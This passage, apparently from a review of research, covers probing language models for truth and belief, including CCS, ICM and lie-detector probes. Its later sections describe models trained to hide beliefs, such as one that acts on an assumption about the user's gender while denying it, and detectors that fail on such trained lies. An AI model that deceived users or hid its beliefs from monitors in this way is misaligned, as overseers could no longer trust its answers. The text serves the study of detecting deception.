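Farquhar and colleagues deliberately added a distraction in their other experiments, but for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they compared three prompts that a researcher might naturally use. The first contained only the question of whether an answer was true. The second introduced a Professor Smith who had instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and the third gave the same instructions without the professor. On Chinchilla, both prompts with instructions improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models.

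Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method which detected knowledge would not depend on such details. But a model may not compute whether a statement is true unless the prompt calls for it, in which case the problem is not with the probe. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral-7B with a different set of misleading claims, and their results help to decide between these explanations. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

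| Method | Default | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the activations contained about the same amount of linear information about truth in each case. The instructions seem to have made that information more prominent, as the DeepMind explanation predicts.

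### Simulated characters

A future method could add consistency tests beyond negation, such as whether a feature handles conjunctions correctly. Farquhar and colleagues expect such tests to rule out distractions like "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated characters, which would also pass if the character is coherent.

Burns had replied to this kind of objection that truth-like features should be few enough to list and check. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people, and models can store a great many features. A model could also represent the beliefs of non-human agents. The team thought that a misaligned superintelligent system would probably have a good model of an aligned one. It might even represent an agent almost identical to itself but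 wrong about the question at hand, since imagining that one is wrong is a useful way to reason. Easy test questions would not separate that agent's beliefs from the system's own.

In a forum post about the paper, five of the six authors said they were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help with implementing alignment strategies, and about 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency methods in general. They said they would be more optimistic if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, or found an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge was among the features recovered. The 70% figure seems about right for an argument that rests mainly on what ought to be useful to a language model. Later experiments on role-playing models test that argument more directly.

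### Removing the distraction first

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair CCS by removing prominent distractions before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. Each pair has one true text and one false one, so truth should cancel out in the average, but "Banana" remains because it is in both. The method then groups pairs with similar averages and normalises the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each group.

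This works because the troublesome combination is constant within each group. If every text in a group ends in "Banana", the combination is always high for "positive" and always low for "negative", so subtracting the two averages removes it. Whether the answer is true still varies within the group, so subtracting the averages does not remove that information.

On Mistral-7B, with the film-review dataset, the percentages of correct answers were:

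| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77 | 77 |
| PCA | 51 | 68 |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 81 | 69 |
| Supervised probe | 94 | 85 |

Cluster normalisation recovered much of the lost accuracy, except for PCA in the Alice experiment. The original problem was also less clear in that experiment than on Chinchilla, because most ordinary CCS probes failed to predict the review's sentiment but only a few predicted Alice's opinion instead.

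The method did not reduce sensitivity to the professor prompt, and Laurito and colleagues do not claim that it separates a model's knowledge from a character's. It could hardly do so, because whether most people would accept a statement cancels out of the average just as its truth does, so both survive the normalisation. Its benefit also seems to depend on the setting. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied it to mathematics problems with a professor's opinion added and found no appreciable gain for either CCS or PCA.

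### Searching for labels that predict one another

The other repair gives up probes. It is internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the label search that Burns later worked on with Wen and colleagues. ICM gives a labelled dataset D the score

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D), the mutual predictability, is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each example's label given all the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labeled "true". α sets the balance between the two terms.

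The search typically starts from eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally ones that lower it, which helps it escape a poor start. The table shows the percentage accuracy that Wen and colleagues report after fine-tuning. The tasks cover mathematics solutions (GSM8K), misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). The last column shows the results of fine-tuning on correct labels or, for Alpaca, on crowdsourced human judgments.

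| Dataset | CCS | ICM | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The comparison with CCS is uneven, since ICM retrains the model and CCS fits only a linear probe. Still, the TruthfulQA result is encouraging, because labels that followed popular belief would often be wrong on its questions. Wen and colleagues could not check whether the Llama models had seen the benchmark in training, although the models scored only about 60% on it before retraining.

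Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to the DeepMind critique, and it answers part of it. A model can't predict one coin toss from others, so ICM rejects the random feature in the table of four questions, which CCS cannot do. But the model could easily predict labels that marked every "Banana" text as true, and it could also predict labels that followed Alice's opinions. Mutual predictability favours labels that follow any single concept the model can recognise, whether or not that concept is truth.

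A theoretical account leads to much the same worry. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and related methods as searches for the behaviour that is most likely as a whole under the pretrained model, or equivalently has the shortest description under that model. The paper argues that this model is the best practical prior because it has learned from the largest available sample of data. That is a good reason to trust the model in general, but a weaker one on questions where the data is misleading.

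The sun-poem test that ICM failed was impossible by design, because the task description never mentioned the sun. Canavan and colleagues set fairer tests, in which the prompt names the concept they want but another concept is more prominent. In place of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute. In this method, a model labels examples over several rounds and sees its previous labels each time. Earlier work had found that its labels are about as accurate as ICM's.

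They first gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a mathematics problem and a professor's opinion that agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Every method lost accuracy, most by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than two. Accuracy therefore fell more with distractions that probably stood out more to the model.

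In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. All the methods except ensembles of PCA probes gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This may be partly because a model of that size probably does not know whether many of the statements are true. That explanation is less plausible for a test on news-site comments, where the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit and the text itself contained the answer. Most methods still tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness, including probes trained with labels on an easier task. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception and tracked explicitness better, so the evidence on methods like ICM is mixed.

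## Levinstein and Herrmann's objections, and later tests of whether probes read belief

The DeepMind team added distractions to the text, but a probe can also go wrong on plain factual statements. About six months earlier, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had tested one probe trained with labels and one trained with CCS on such statements, and both kinds failed. The two philosophers argued that neither labels nor logical consistency can single out truth, and asked what a probe would have to find for its output to count as a model's belief.

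### Probes that failed on negated sentences

The labelled probes followed a design by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks on 6,084 true and false statements about six subjects, including animals, companies and scientific facts. To check whether a probe generalized, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this on LLaMA 30b, a decoder-only model from Meta with 60 layers, and added a seventh dataset about capital cities. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The figures are percentages of correct answers.

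| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. A last-layer probe that ignored "not" would give each negated statement the same answer as the original and score only about 17%. The probe scored 40.8%, between these two figures, so negation affected its output, but not in the right way. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data still left the probes not far above chance. These probes had evidently learned something other than truth. This does not show that LLaMA lacks a representation of truth, since the original training data contained few negations.

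For CCS, Levinstein and Herrmann paired each statement with its negation, so a contrast pair might be "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat".

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output without "not" | Average output with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The losses are far below the 0.2 that a constant output can achieve, yet accuracy across all their training runs ranged from 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest score CCS can get. At the last layer, the probe gave a probability near 1 to most sentences without a "not" and near 0 to most sentences with one. This keeps the loss tiny but is right about half the time. At layer 52, the probe found some other feature unrelated to truth. Since Roger had also found accurate probes with a high loss, the loss is a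 poor guide to accuracy.

Levinstein and Herrmann applied normalisation, which should have hidden the negation. However, the probe in their tables is a neural network with a hidden layer of 100 neurons, whereas Burns and colleagues used linear probes. After normalisation, both groups of activations average zero, so a linear probe's score before the sigmoid, θ·φ̃(x) + b, averages b in both groups. It could produce average outputs like 0.968 and 0.035 only if a few extreme sentences in each group balanced all the rest. A nonlinear network can use other differences between the groups, such as which numbers in the activation tend to rise together. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes across the methods they tried, but they give figures only for this one.

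Their result is therefore weak evidence that linear CCS probes would detect negation. The failure at layer 52 is harder to dismiss, because DeepMind's experiments showed that linear probes can also find features unrelated to truth. But CCS sometimes works on short factual statements, as Schouten and Bloem later showed with statements about cities.

### What labels and consistency leave open

A probe trained on labelled statements learns any mistakes in the labels, so researchers must leave out disputed or vague statements, such as "France is hexagonal". Among the remaining statements, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. Mistaken labels make this problem worse. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which many textbooks repeat but which is not clearly true. If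 that claim is labelled "true", a probe that tracks what textbooks assert fits the data better than one that tracks truth.

CCS avoids labels, but Levinstein and Herrmann argued that consistency cannot isolate truth either. Let x be a statement and P(x) the claim that x is commonly believed. The probabilities of any proposition and its negation sum to one, and the negation of "x is true and commonly believed" is "x is false or not commonly believed". So

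Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

"True and commonly believed" thus obeys the same rule as "true", and so does "true or commonly believed".

This identity proves less about CCS than it seems to. It pairs a proposition with its own negation, but CCS applies one property to two statements, x and not-x. Suppose that x is "Lightning can strike the same place twice", which is true, and that most people disbelieve it:

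| Property | Value for x | Value for not-x | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commonly believed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

CCS would penalise a probe for "true and commonly believed" on every such misconception in its data, but not a probe for "commonly believed", which Levinstein and Herrmann also mention as a rival. Their argument is therefore strongest when the rival is what a person or group believes, which is also what the human simulator and the DeepMind team's simulated characters represent. Levinstein and Herrmann expected that testing the other rules of probability would exclude some rivals but leave many. A test with conjunctions, for instance, might exclude majority opinion, since most people can accept A and most can accept B while most reject "A and B", but it would not exclude the beliefs of one coherent person.

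### When a probe's output is a belief

Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. One problem is that CCS probabilities do not measure the model's confidence. If a probe assigns 0.6 and 0.4 to the two halves of a pair, its loss is 0.4² = 0.16. Assigning 0.99 and 0.01 instead cuts the loss to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme probabilities however uncertain the model is. At best, CCS can therefore show which answer a model accepts.

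The other problem is whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he buys shares based on his own predictions. The example illustrates the second of three conditions that Jacqueline Harding had proposed for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is evidence only about the first condition. To test the second, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

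Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether language models have beliefs. Critics such as Murray Shanahan had argued that a language model only predicts which words follow which, and so has no notion of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann replied that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need true beliefs about companies to make one. Tracking truth could help a model predict text in the same way, though it would not help with every task, so they regarded the question as largely empirical.

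In later work they set out what such evidence should look like. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions that the model should be able to answer.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent answers across negations, conjunctions and paraphrases.
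- **Uniformity:** one way of decoding it works in every domain, from cities to numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, because other properties coincide with truth on labelled data and too many other structures are coherent. CCS checks only one part of coherence, consistency under negation. The four criteria together are a clear improvement, but a representation of what most people accept could still do well on all of them. It would be right on uncontroversial questions, fairly coherent and applicable to any subject, and using it would help a model predict human writing. To exclude it, researchers would need questions that most people get wrong but the model does not.

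### Models trained to give wrong answers

Later experiments tried to separate what a model knows from what it outputs. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on 12 datasets to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 21 + 34 = 65. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the model's output is unreliable.

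They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The floor was 0.53, from Bob's answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The table shows the percentage of the gap between floor and ceiling that each method recovered on Bob's hard questions.

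| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on contrast pairs | 75 | – |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54 | 36 |
| CCS | 54 | 15 |

When the questions were no harder than those in training, the labelled probe recovered 89% of the gap. Probes trained only in Alice's contexts thus still gave correct answers in Bob's, which suggests that the middle layers represent the right answer whichever character is speaking. This is some evidence against the worry that a probe must follow the character in the prompt, although Bob is just a keyword that triggers one fixed error, which is much simpler than the characters the DeepMind team had in mind.

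CCS itself did less well. Burns had defended it against Roger by noting that a method without labels can train on the questions that need answering. In Mallen and colleagues' tests, doing so cut the share of the gap that CCS recovered from 54% to 15%, and they concluded that CCS and PCA gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. CCS was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt template but nothing with a mixture of templates, while the labelled probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. One would expect both results if added variety makes features other than truth more prominent.

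CCS did have one advantage. If a CCS or PCA probe did well on Alice's easy questions, it nearly always did well on Bob's hard ones too, whereas labelled probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues suggested building the CCS and PCA probes' tendency into a labelled method.

### Models with verified hidden beliefs

A model trained to give a false answer may be lying, but it may also have come to believe the answer or learned it as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

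They therefore trained 13 models from two versions of Qwen, a family of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One set of models had a hidden belief that the user was female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, these models reasoned that the user was a woman and used feminine forms, but when asked directly, they denied knowing the user's gender. To check that the models held such beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded any response in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Because the models had been trained on written reasoning, that reasoning might not reflect how they reached their answers, so the researchers also gave some of the models new tasks in which the belief mattered only indirectly. The models with the gender belief acted on it in 60% of cases on the older version of Qwen and 78% on the newer one.

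The table shows the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. The original Qwen models produced the prompted lies when instructed or pressured to lie.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
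| Unrelated questions | Output probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A separate model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. The Apollo probe's collapse is partly due to its threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. The probe's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies above honest answers.

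The probes also did badly for different reasons. When the researchers prompted an untrained model to keep the same gender secret, the Apollo probe still did badly, so it was failing on this kind of lie even when the lying wasn't trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 there, which suggests that training caused its decline.

Cooney and colleagues did not test CCS. All three detectors learned from examples labelled as honest or deceptive, so a lack of labels does not explain their failure. The result is still discouraging for CCS, which would have to find the hidden belief with less guidance. The secrets in this study also concern the user or the model's own conduct, while researchers have mostly tested CCS on questions about text and general facts.

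### Role-played personas

The DeepMind team had argued that a probe might detect the beliefs of whichever character a model was simulating. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight earlier probes with 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The test used 8,916 answers from three models, half from a persona and half from the ordinary assistant.

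In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. Most probes did well, but they could have been recognising the persona's prompt. In the second test, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the persona's prompt. They also built three sets of questions in which truth conflicted with something that often accompanies it. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The choices were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The figures are AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier designs and the researchers' own probe.

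| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest chat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

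A score near zero means that a probe ranked the answers almost perfectly in reverse. On the compliance test, these four probes ranked the answer that followed instructions above the true one. Two of them still performed well with the personas, so a probe's output need not match the beliefs of the character in the prompt.

The new probe's training data included questions that the model had been instructed to answer wrongly, so the true answer was not the one that followed the instruction. As von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the probe's perfect score on the compliance test unsurprising, but its success with the personas is more impressive. However, the method needs labels to determine which property the probe learns. On these questions, one answer is true and the other follows the instruction, so a probe that tracked either property could achieve a low CCS loss.

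None of the eight earlier probes used CCS. Researchers trained six on examples sorted by label or by instruction, and derived the other two from the contrast between "yes" and "no" as answers to a single question. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, and they kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly. A probe that passes is unaffected by the persona, but it might still track what the assistant would say or what most people accept.

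### A probe that negated the output

If a model lies on a question with two possible answers, the correct answer is the opposite of its output. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reports a probe that scored 0.985 on such a task. He then fitted the probe on honest answers and tested it on lies, so that reversing the output would no longer work, and its accuracy dropped to chance. This is a real case of the uncle example, because the probe's original accuracy came from reversing what the model was about to say.

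CCS can make the same error. A probe can have a low loss by tracking whether an answer is the one the model will give, because that is true of exactly one half of each contrast pair. If the model lies on every question, this probe picks the false answer every time, and the usual scoring rule, which allows its labels to be reversed, gives it 100% accuracy. A high CCS score on a consistently lying model would therefore be poor evidence that CCS had found what the model knows.

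Dingeto's own method passed the test. It uses multiple-choice questions, mostly with four options, and reads the model's activation at the end of each option. For questions that the model answers correctly when honest, it subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from that of the right one, then averages these differences to get a direction. On new questions, it assumes that the model recognises the option whose activation lies furthest along this direction as correct. Across eight models instructed to answer wrongly, the method identified the correct option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions that the models could not answer.

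The method needs labels showing which answers were correct, although Dingeto calls it "reference-free". A variant closer to CCS subtracts the average activation across each question's options, then applies PCA. With two options, this amounts to PCA on contrast pairs without the normalisation. On three datasets it scored 0.812, 0.889 and 0.788, compared with 0.825, 0.898 and 0.854 for the labelled direction, although labels still helped to choose which component to use. The result supports the earlier finding that contrasts between answers account for most of the performance and that the CCS loss is unnecessary.

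Dingeto also tested whether the model uses the direction. Adding it to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma 2 choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction can therefore influence the answer, which is part of what Levinstein and Herrmann asked for. Removing the direction did not show that the model needs it.
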